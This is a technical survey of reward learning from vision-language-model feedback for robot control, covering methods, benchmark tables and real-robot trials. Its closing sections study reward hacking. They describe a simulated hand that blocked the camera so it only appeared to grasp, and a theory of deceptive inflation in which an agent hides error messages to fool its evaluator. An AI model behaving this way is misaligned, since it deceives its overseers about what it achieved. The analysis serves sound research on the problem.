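| Shear Sheep | 67% ± 25 | 47% ± 9 | 47% ± 38 | 70% ± 10 |
| Hunt Cow | 58% ± 33 | 15% ± 13 | 29% ± 22 | 52% ± 2 |
| Average | 66% | 46% | 45% | 76% |

VLM-AR3L leads RL-VLM-F on all four tasks, by 31 percentage points on average. The lead is probably real, but its size on any one task is very uncertain. The paper calls the ± figures standard errors, but another result in the same table is 33% ± 47, and three success rates can't have a standard error that large. Success rates of 100%, 0% and 0% would have exactly that mean and a standard deviation of 47, so the ± figures are probably standard deviations. If so, the average lead is about 2.6 standard errors, and the lead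 on any single task is at most about two.

The 95% figure also doesn't fit the protocol Chen and colleagues describe. Five test episodes per checkpoint can only give multiples of 20%, so three runs can't all have scored 95%, and the figure must come from more episodes. Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates every method's score, probably most for methods whose results vary widely between checkpoints.

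The paper also claims that VLM-AR3L surpasses rewards designed by people. This claim rests mainly on Milk Cow, where the hand-written dense reward did no better than the reward for success alone and even RL-VLM-F beat it. On the other three tasks together, the hand-written reward was ahead, 75% to 69%. A hand-written reward that penalized walking away from the cow might have been a stronger baseline.

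Chen and colleagues attribute RL-VLM-F's weak Minecraft results to long tasks and to states that the reward model hasn't seen before. Length can't be the whole reason, because episodes last 500 steps in both Minecraft and Meta-World. The moving camera seems at least as likely a cause. In Meta-World, the camera is fixed and the object stays near the centre of the picture, whereas in Minecraft the agent can turn and lose sight of the cow. A picture of empty grass doesn't show how far away the cow is, but comparing it with the view from 16 steps earlier, when the cow was still visible, does show that something has gone wrong.

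Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence by training with each half of the reward alone. They report that the absolute reward works well where progress has a clear overall measure, and that the relative reward is more reliable in long or visually ambiguous tasks. In most tasks, they found that the combination was best or close to best. Results changed little with the 16-step offset, or with α unless it was very small or very large.

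Chen and colleagues tried two other ways to get a relative reward, using the small open model Phi-3.5 as the labeller. In the first, the VLM compared pictures at every step of policy training. This did worse than the trained network, despite taking about 20 times as many queries. They think training the network averages out the noise in the VLM's individual answers, much as it does for state scores. The second method subtracted one state score from another. It also did worse, which they attribute to errors in both scores.

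The choice of labeller and the form of the reward seem to matter about equally in Minecraft. With labels from Phi-3.5, VLM-AR3L averaged 64% on the four tasks, well above RL-VLM-F with labels from Gemini, but it averaged only 37% with labels from another small model, MiniCPM. Phi-3.5 was also much less reliable outside Minecraft. The average in Pass Water was 33%, which suggests that one run solved the task and two never did.

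### Shaping that can't change the best policy

Subtracting state scores, the method that did worse in VLM-AR3L, is close to a much older idea that comes with a proof. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what rewards one can add to a task without changing its best policy. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and call it the potential. For a step from state s to state s′, add

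F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward R that the task already has. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels out. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two places doesn't depend on the route. If the episode goes on indefinitely, γᵀ approaches zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

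The guarantee holds for any potential, including a badly wrong one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues later showed that this remains true even when the guarantee has to hold only for a much smaller range of environments.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows the difference on a toy version of the bicycle example. The cyclist loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back also loses 3. The round trip then earns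 (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no bonus.

Potential-based additions can therefore never give a net reward for a loop, so they can't teach an agent to go round the ring. Without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any cycle (Brown University slides, 2024). VLM-AR3L's relative reward breaks this rule, so it can reward laps in RingWorld, but it also risks letting a policy collect reward by approaching and retreating. A designer who wants the rule's protection has to either give up rewarding laps or reward them through the task's own reward R.

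The guarantee only preserves which policies are best under R. If R is 0 everywhere, the shaping terms change every policy's return by the same amount, so all policies tie. Potential-based shaping therefore needs a true reward for the task, or at least a signal of success. RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L use neither.

Without a reward R, subtracting state scores can't teach anything that the scores themselves don't already teach. If the learned reward is the difference between successive scores, one can split it into two parts:

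Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based, so it does not change the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the remainder is a hundredth of the ordinary state score. The best policy is therefore the same as for the absolute reward, and a longer gap between the two pictures changes only the size of that fraction. When this method does worse than a trained two-picture network, the network must provide information that the scores lack, or a signal that is easier to learn from.

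A potential does change how fast a policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much return each action will bring. A potential therefore speeds up learning if it makes those estimates more accurate, and slows it if the agent has to unlearn them.

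### A potential learned from a VLM

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* puts a VLM's preferences in the place where the guarantee makes mistakes least harmful. Its method, VLM-PBRS, trains a reward model r on preference labels, much as RL-VLM-F does, and uses it as the potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), and Φ(s) = 0 if the episode has ended

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in which the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Because the potential never reaches 1, a step that completes the task and ends the episode still earns at least 0.1. If Φ were not set to 0 at the end, the final potential would remain in the sum, and a policy could gain by ending the episode in a state that merely looks good. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes while the policy learns,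 which matters because the VLM labels 20 new pairs every 4,000 steps and each update changes Φ.

Under this reward, finishing earns more than hovering in the earlier example. Suppose the potential is 0.6 just short of the goal. Each step of hovering earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006, for a discounted total of −0.6 over an endless episode. Finishing at once, which ends the episode, earns 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The difference is 1, the true reward for finishing, and it would be the same for any value of the potential.

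The researchers compared four rewards in five runs each: the sparse true reward alone, a dense hand-written reward, the true reward plus RL-VLM-F's learned reward, and the true reward plus the potential-based addition. The labels came from small open models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm and many distracting objects. The researchers measured the discounted return on the true reward, which favours policies that finish early and keep the object in place.

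| Task | Share of labels that were right | True reward plus RL-VLM-F | VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Beat the dense hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 55% | Similar to VLM-PBRS | Faster than the true reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Similar to VLM-PBRS | Faster than the true reward alone |
| Turn a stove knob | 70% | Interfered with learning | Faster than the true reward alone |
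| Flip a light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Faster than the true reward alone |
| Open a drawer, open a door | 48%, 49% | Fell below the true reward alone | Slightly better than the true reward alone |

With the true reward alone, runs that happened to reach the goal soon learned the task, but many never reached it. On the button and window tasks, every VLM-PBRS run was close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable.

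The comparison with RL-VLM-F is the most informative, because both methods had the same true reward and learned from the same kind of labels. When RL-VLM-F adds the state score directly, the policy collects a wrongly high score at every step it spends in that state, and the total can outweigh the reward for doing the task. With VLM-PBRS, the agent gains that score only once, on arrival, and loses it on leaving. This result may not apply to RL-VLM-F as Wang and colleagues used it, though, since they had a stronger labeller and no true reward to add.

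In another test on the door-opening task, the researchers replaced the VLM with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 policies at each setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear benefits from 60% accuracy upwards. When every label was wrong, the policies did worse at first than policies trained on the true reward alone, because the potential led them away from the door. They still learned the task, as the guarantee would suggest. A misleading potential can reduce a policy's total reward by at most 0.9, while every step with the door open adds 1.

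More surprisingly, the policies trained on entirely wrong labels eventually did better than those trained on the true reward alone. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential makes the agent explore more. Another possible explanation is that VLM-PBRS learned from more recent experience, because its replay buffer held 200,000 steps, compared with a million in the runs with the sparse and dense rewards. Either way, some of its lead over the true reward alone doesn't come from the VLM's knowledge. Policies trained with random labels and the same buffer would be a better baseline for measuring what the VLM's labels add.

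The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and a training run of a million steps may not find that policy. A potential can therefore still do harm if it keeps the agent away from the goal for the whole run. In the simulator, the true reward R comes from the object's exact position. Outside the simulator, it requires a sensor or a success test. If a VLM does that job too, its mistakes become errors in R, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

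## Does it work on real robots, and with ready-made reward models?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, which can run hundreds of thousands of steps unattended, reset the scene after every attempt and check success exactly. A real arm may need a second for each step, someone has to reset the scene by hand, for example by closing a drawer, and a policy that is still learning can break things. One way to avoid most of these problems is to learn from recordings of a robot at work.

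### Learning from recordings

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts RL-VLM-F to a fixed set of recordings. The VLM labels random pairs of recorded images as before, and the resulting reward model scores every recorded step. The policy then learns from the scored recordings without running the robot, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

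An ordinary critic is unreliable here. It estimates the value of a state from the best action available there, which may be one that no recording contains. If it overrates that action, no new experience will correct it. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids the problem by using only recorded actions. One network estimates Q, the return that follows a recorded action, and a second estimates V, the value of the state, by minimising

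loss = w × (Q − V)², where w = τ if Q is above V, and 1 − τ if Q is below V

With τ = 0.9, for example, the loss is nine times as large when V is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so V settles near the value of the better recorded actions. The policy then imitates the recordings, weighting each action by exp[β(Q − V)]. With β = 3, an action whose estimated return is 0.5 above V gets about 4.5 times the weight of one whose estimated return equals V.

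Venkataraman and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with recordings of three qualities. These are the success rates for Open Drawer:

| Recordings of | IQL, benchmark's reward | IQL, reward from VLM labels | IQL, same reward for every step | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 99% | 91% | 19% | 4% |
| A partly trained policy | 95% | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| An expert policy | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

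The learned reward made a large difference only with the random recordings. With expert recordings, even a misleading reward did little harm. When three quarters of the labels were wrong, the policy still opened the drawer 92% of the time. The 91% in the first row, however, was achieved with a reward model that had probably seen more open drawers than random movements would produce. Venkataraman and colleagues reused labels from the original RL-VLM-F experiments, where the policy was improving as the VLM labelled its images.

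When 25% of the labels were deliberately made wrong, the method tolerated the errors on the random drawer recordings, but success on the drawer recordings from the partly trained policy fell from 95% to 52%. Another test made errors more likely when the two states were more alike, as happens with a real VLM. Success on the random drawer recordings then fell to 0%, although the same kind of error did much less damage on the random recordings of the other three tasks. Enough swapped labels between similar pictures can apparently make the reward favor the wrong states.

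The real-robot test was a dressing task in which a Sawyer arm pulls one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. The data were recordings of 485 attempts, some of them failures, from an earlier study with people. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of camera images, but the reward model and the policy used point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions on the garment and the arm, measured with a depth camera. The labeller and the reward model can therefore use different inputs, as long as both inputs are recorded at the same moments.

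To keep the tests safe and controlled, the researchers replaced the person with a manikin or a second robot arm. They measured how much of the arm the sleeve covered, over five attempts with each of three garments. On the manikin, the new policy and a strong imitation method both covered about 90%. On the robot arm, whose shape is unlike anything in the recordings, the new policy covered 83% and the imitation method 32%. The imitation method kept pushing forward when the forearm pointed sideways, and the sleeve got stuck.

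This is good evidence that the whole procedure works on cloth, where RL-VLM-F fell short in simulation. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's labels helped, because the dressing test didn't include a policy trained by IQL with a constant reward, so some of the gain may come from IQL itself. GPT-4o also sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed, and it once reported a clothes hanger that wasn't there.

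### Learning on the robot itself

Wu and colleagues ran the full SPEAR loop, including its selection of pairs that the VLM can probably judge, on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot. The arm had to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball while a fixed camera recorded it from the side. It moved at most 2 cm per step. After every ten 50-step episodes, Qwen3-VL-8B compared 20 pairs on a lab workstation.

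| Task | Steps until the policy converged | Comparisons | Episodes, each with a reset by hand | Time in motion and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 | 364 | About 5.6 hours |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 | 332 | About 5.1 hours |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 | 252 | About 3.9 hours |

The last two columns are calculated from the published schedule of one second per step and five seconds between episodes, and leave out the time for resets and queries. The number of comparisons is much smaller than the 20,000 allowed in RL-VLM-F for a simulated drawer. Wu and colleagues report that the arm learned all three tasks, but they give no success rates and don't compare SPEAR with any other method on the robot. A policy can also converge on behavior that doesn't accomplish the task, so the trial mainly shows that the loop can run on real hardware within a day.

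The learned reward was not enough on its own. While exploring, the arm sometimes pushed hard against a handle, so Wu and colleagues limited where it could move. They also added a small hand-designed penalty for when something blocks the arm from completing a commanded movement. Calculating the penalty requires only the arm's commanded and actual positions, which a still image of the scene doesn't supply.

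### Preferences that depend on the instruction

A reward model trained for one drawer is useless for a window. A ready-made model, which somebody trains once for many tasks, must take the instruction as an input and judge the same video differently when the instruction changes. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build training labels for this without asking a person or a VLM to compare anything:

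| The two videos | The instruction | The label |
|---|---|---|
| Both show task A | Task A | The more skilful attempt is better |
| Both show task A | Task B | Equally good |
| One shows task A, the other task B | Task A | The video of task A is better |

The skill levels are known in advance because expert videos come from a program that does the task, medium ones from the same program stopped halfway through the task's stages, and the rest from random movements. The model, built on CLIP, scores each video against the instruction and learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. Under the third rule, if the instruction is to open a drawer, a video of random movements beside the drawer ranks above a perfect attempt at opening a door. A model could learn that rule just by recognising the drawer, so the rule teaches it less about skill than the first one does.

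Liu and colleagues trained on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested on the other five, all in simulation. On the new tasks, 97.4% of the model's labels agreed with the benchmark's own reward. However, the new tasks included closing a drawer and a door, and the training tasks included opening both. Accuracy stayed at 97.0% when the instruction named the wrong colour for an object, which Liu and colleagues count as good generalisation. But a model that ignores colour would get the same result, and it would be of little use for telling a red cup from a blue one.

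Liu and colleagues then trained policies by IQL on 100 labels per task. The average success rate was 71.0% with VLP's labels and 62.9% with labels from the benchmark's reward. On two of the five tasks, the two sets of labels were identical. On Button Press, only about seven labels in 100 differed, yet the success rate was 90.1% with VLP's labels and 72.6% with the benchmark's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward misrepresents the task. They may be right, but if all five runs used the same 100 pairs, a different 100 might have given a different result.

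### Turning successes into failures

There is plenty of video of real robots, but it shows few failures to learn from because laboratories mostly record successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns these successes into failures in two ways. The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short.

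In the first method, GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A small language model then writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks each one against the video and rejects those that don't fit. Together with RoboArena, a collection of real attempts that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

Each example has a score from 1 to 5 for the state at the end of the episode. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 a single minor requirement unmet, and 5 complete success. Lee and colleagues chose five levels after an experiment in simulation, where policies learned more slowly from a model trained to predict only success or failure. A continuous score worked no better than five levels and is harder for people to apply consistently.

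Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 other models on 2,831 examples. They measured each model's error as the average distance between its predicted scores and the correct ones. If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error, all sources | Average error, RoboArena only |
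|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

No model did well everywhere. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. On one set of household tasks, the extra training raised its error from 0.70 to 1.20, while a Gemini model had an error of 0.10. The latest model in the comparison with a release date in its name is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

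GPT-5 mini's second place may be inflated, because the model helped write the artificial examples and filtered out those that conflicted with its own judgments. A person then checked every test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

The artificial failures were essential. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without them, its error rose from 1.03 to 1.45.

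For the test on a robot, they used a WidowX arm with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. This policy turns random noise into movements, and the learning algorithm improved it by choosing better noise. Each episode earned one reward at the end. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. These are the success rates over 20 attempts:

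| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B achieved 64% of the improvement that human rewards gave on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task. Human rewards led to five more successes in 20 on the monkey and only two more on the drawer, a gap that could easily be chance. RoboReward's lead over the Gemini model is less likely to be chance. Although Google trained the Gemini model for robotics, it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the failed attempt, its description had the gripper closing on the handle and pulling.

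### Adding comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt is hard to score, because the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses progress scores for expert demonstrations and comparisons for failed attempts. The scores in a demonstration rise evenly from 0 to 1, so frame t of T has the target t/T. A failed attempt needs only a label marking the expert's attempt at the same task as better.

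Two other kinds of comparison need no failures. As in VLP, a video that matches the instruction ranks above a video of another task. A video that runs forwards also ranks above one that rewinds partway through, because the rewinding looks like a robot undoing its work. The model, Robometer, learns from about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, many times as many trajectories as RoboReward uses. It predicts progress and success at every frame, and when given two videos, it also predicts which is better. Policies learn from the progress estimate, which the comparisons improve indirectly because all the predictions share one network.

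Liang and colleagues measured what each part adds, on videos from laboratories that contributed nothing to the training data:

| Training | Frames of a success in the right order | Attempts ranked by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both columns are correlations, and 1 is perfect. In the second, 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs of attempts are in the right order if there are no ties. The first column hardly changes, so a model can follow a successful attempt almost perfectly and still rate failures too highly. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the ranking and the 8B version 0.47, but they give only five different scores, and the resulting ties lower this measure.

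On a real robot arm, a pretrained policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. Learning from Robometer's rewards raised its success rate to 85% within 45 minutes, while RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Episodes also ended when the reward model detected success, and RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had trained RoboReward to score whole episodes, so it was less suited to this use than Robometer, which has a separate output for success.

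Companies use related models too. For its π*0.6 model, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a network to estimate the remaining distance to the goal, according to Liang and colleagues.

### Fresh labels or a ready-made model?

Building a ready-made reward model means collecting videos and training a model with billions of parameters, but each new task then needs only an instruction, whereas SPEAR made at least 500 new comparisons per task. Robometer's 45 minutes can't be fairly compared with SPEAR's four to six hours, because SPEAR's policy was trained from scratch. None of the five papers tests both approaches on the same robot and task.

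Automatic rewards also save less human labour than they seem to while people still reset the scene, because whoever closes the drawer after each attempt could record whether it was open. Lee and colleagues' training runs lasted 6,000 steps, or about 90 full-length episodes, and a person can give 90 yes-or-no answers in a few minutes. Automatic rewards will matter more when robots can reset their own scenes or when many robots learn at once.

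A ready-made reward model finishes training before the new policy exists, so it may never have seen the mistakes that this policy makes. Christiano and colleagues found the same weakness when they collected all their human labels at the start. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may misjudge rare failures, and that it can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effects are visible. SPEAR, unlike a ready-made model, gets new labels for the policy's latest behaviour every 500 steps.

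Fresh labels solve only part of this problem, because the VLM that gives them doesn't learn from the policy either. On the robot, SPEAR's labels come from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Lee and colleagues used to build RoboReward 8B. Any systematic error Qwen3-VL-8B makes will recur in every new round of labels.

Further training can also improve a ready-made model. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, using a method that needs only one graphics processor. Its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.79, while an ordinary Qwen3-VL with the same extra training reached 0.07. However, the outcomes of these recordings were already known. For a new robot, someone would still have to label which attempts had failed.

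## What can a reward miss when every label is right?

Suppose a VLM always picked the picture that better met the stated goal, as far as anyone could tell from the two pictures. A reward model trained on its labels could still lead a policy to do things its designer would object to. The goal sentence may leave out something the designer cares about, or the pictures may not show it.

### What the goal sentence leaves out

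For Sweep Into, Chen and colleagues gave the VLM the goal "minimise the distance between the green cube and the hole". A perfect labeller would compare two distances and ignore everything else in the pictures. A designer who wanted the same job done on a kitchen table would probably care about more than that:

| Unstated wish | Could a still image show whether the arm met it? |
|---|---|
| Don't press hard on the cube or the table | No |
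| Don't move fast near people | No |
| Don't strain the arm's joints | No |
| Don't knock over other objects | Yes, if they are in view |
| Don't scratch the table | Sometimes |

The reward can work against these wishes, because the policy gets a higher return by finishing sooner. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 per step while the cube is on the table and 0.8 per step once it is in the hole. With a discount factor of 0.99, getting the cube there at step 50 instead of step 100 adds about 14 to the return. If the faster push also knocks over a cup, the reward doesn't drop, so training favours the faster push.

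People often fill in such omissions without being asked. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares two ways of training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, and rewarded it more at greater height. The robot learned to flip, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip learned from about 900 human comparisons. A person comparing two clips can prefer the more graceful one without a definition of elegance, so the labels can reflect a preference that nobody wrote down. The evidence here is only the researchers' impression of two animations.

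A VLM might do the same and prefer the picture with the cup still standing. However, the prompt asks only which image better achieves the goal, and the usual accuracy check discourages labels based on anything else. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with the benchmark's own reward, which for Sweep Into has no term for other objects. If the VLM had accepted 2 cm of extra distance to keep a cup upright, that label would have counted as wrong. Choosing a labeller by this kind of accuracy would therefore favour the one that interprets the goal most literally.

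### Longer prompts and added penalties

The obvious remedy is to add the missing wishes to the instructions, which can work well when a wish is visible and doesn't conflict with the goal. For a simulated four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". Training on these labels produced a clearly better policy than training on labels that a program generated from the benchmark's reward. That reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was simple and helped less.

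When a wish conflicts with the goal, the VLM has to trade one off against the other, and the right label depends on the prompt's wording. In the Pass Water task, Wang and colleagues told the VLM to avoid spilling "too many" droplets, while Chen and colleagues asked for the container to be "as close to the red circle as possible without spilling". Suppose one picture shows the glass 0.5 units from the target with nothing spilled, and a second shows it on the target with 2% of the water spilled. The hand-written reward gives them −0.5 and −0.2, so it ranks the second picture higher. But the first is better if "without spilling" is read strictly, and either choice is defensible under "too many".

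Adding force, speed and untouched objects to the distance gives four quantities, and any two of them could conflict. A prompt that specified how to resolve every conflict would be a reward formula in English, and the VLM would have to estimate its terms visually. A vaguer prompt leaves the trade-offs to the VLM. The designer can discover them only by training a policy and watching it, and then rewords the prompt if they are wrong. Booth and colleagues found the same trial and error among people who write rewards by hand.

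The designer could instead leave the prompt alone and subtract a measured penalty:

reward = learned reward − λ × force

The weight λ is hard to choose because the learned reward has no fixed unit, and the differences between rewards change as the reward model trains. A penalty of 0.1 per step is half of a reward difference of 0.2, but only a fifteenth of a difference of 1.5. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread, which would steady the overall scale, but the reward for a centimetre of progress could still change after each update. Penalties can be worth the effort, and Wu and colleagues added one for blocked movements on their real arm. However, someone has to think of each penalty and set its weight.

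### A hand between the camera and the object

Even a complete instruction can't help if the image doesn't show whether the robot did the task. OpenAI describes a case in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A single camera shows depth poorly, so a hand hovering 10 cm in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. A gripper 90 cm from the camera looks only 11% larger than the same gripper at 100 cm. The people judging the clips had little to go on, so it was reasonable to choose the one that looked most like a grasp. This could happen without the policy planning to deceive anyone, because the hand could have drifted in front of the object by chance, and hovering there is much easier than grasping.

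The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed the pictures but not the learning algorithm, and it required somebody to notice that the grasps weren't real. Wang and colleagues' invisible robot would prevent this particular error, since an invisible hand can't cover anything, but their pictures can't show a real grasp either.

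### A theory of partly informed evaluators

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens in general when people judge behaviour that they see only in part. They make these assumptions:

- The policy acts on the full state, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file.
- The evaluator knows what each possible course of events is worth. From the observations, they form a belief about what happened, as a set of probabilities, and work out the expected return.
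- The evaluator chooses between two sets of observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, applied to those expected returns.
- The learning algorithm has unlimited comparisons and treats the evaluator as someone who saw everything.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm learns how good each course of events looks, and the policy maximises its apparent return instead of its true return. When something looks better than it is, the difference is the overestimation error. When it looks worse than it is, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, both relative to the truly best policy:

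- **Deceptive inflation:** the learned policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the learned policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. It pays to make its good work visible.

Neither definition requires any intention on the policy's part. Lang and colleagues prove that if the learned policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look the best, then the learned policy must show at least one of these failures. The theorem requires that the same state always produces the same observation. The reason is short. For any policy,

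apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

The learned policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so the left side is larger for the learned policy. The right side must be larger too, so the learned policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The driver alone is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation raises the total to 11, and a failed one lowers it to −4. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, which lowers the total to −5 if the installation fails. In the log, this hidden failure looks exactly like stopping after the driver.

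Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. That log then looks worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Installing with errors hidden looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The last two columns repeat the calculation for an installation that works 10% of the time and an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure:

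| What the agent does after the driver | True value (50%, 50%) | Apparent value (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Apparent value (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. If the evaluator is suspicious, the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up, and this is overjustification. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in this example it stops the hiding only once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

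### From log files to camera images

The theory is about people who judge AI assistants, and Lang and colleagues tested it with a simulated evaluator on toy tasks. Little in the mathematics requires a human, though, because the evaluator's belief can be any set of probabilities. It could describe a VLM's guesses about what an image leaves out. RL-VLM-F has the same imbalance of information, since its policy gets exact positions from the simulator while the VLM gets a camera image.

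A made-up version of the robot hand example shows how this can happen with a VLM. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the VLM can tell them apart unless the hand covers the object, in which case it assumes a 50% chance of a real grasp. A policy that succeeds in 30% of its attempts then gets an average reward of 0.3 for trying to grasp and 0.5 for hovering in front of the object, so training favours hovering. At a success rate of 70%, training would favour grasping. Hovering therefore has the largest advantage early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds, and a policy that settles on hovering gets no more practice at grasping. Overjustification might look like an arm lifting each object towards the camera before putting it where it belongs.

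The exact thresholds don't apply to VLMs, because a VLM compares two images against a sentence describing the task, and its choices may not follow from a consistent belief about returns. A VLM can also abstain when the object is hidden, which Lang and colleagues' evaluator can't do. RL-VLM-F drops the pairs on which the VLM abstains, so the reward for images where a hand covers the object depends on which other images the reward model represents similarly.

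The VLM in RL-VLM-F has less information about the policy than a person can gather by watching it. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the observations would judge that policy's average return correctly. People don't reach this ideal, but someone who has watched a hand hover in front of objects for an hour may begin to suspect that it isn't grasping them. Each query to the VLM contains only two images and a goal, with no record of what the policy usually does.

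In RL-VLM-F, the reward model receives only the image, so it can't distinguish a real grasp from a fake one that looks identical, even if the labeller has full knowledge of the state.

### Supplying the missing information

A second camera at the side would show the gap between the hand and the object, but the VLM would then have to compare four pictures instead of two. Chen and colleagues avoided this kind of query because they considered it less reliable. Depth markings like OpenAI's white lines don't require extra pictures. Neither a second camera nor markings would show force unless something visibly bends or breaks.

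Video can show speed, the path of the arm and a wobbling cup. Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons of longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. The reward model also needs several frames as input, because if it scores each frame separately, a cube sliding gently past a point gets the same reward there as a cube flying past it. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the last four frames, and the same could be done for a robot arm.

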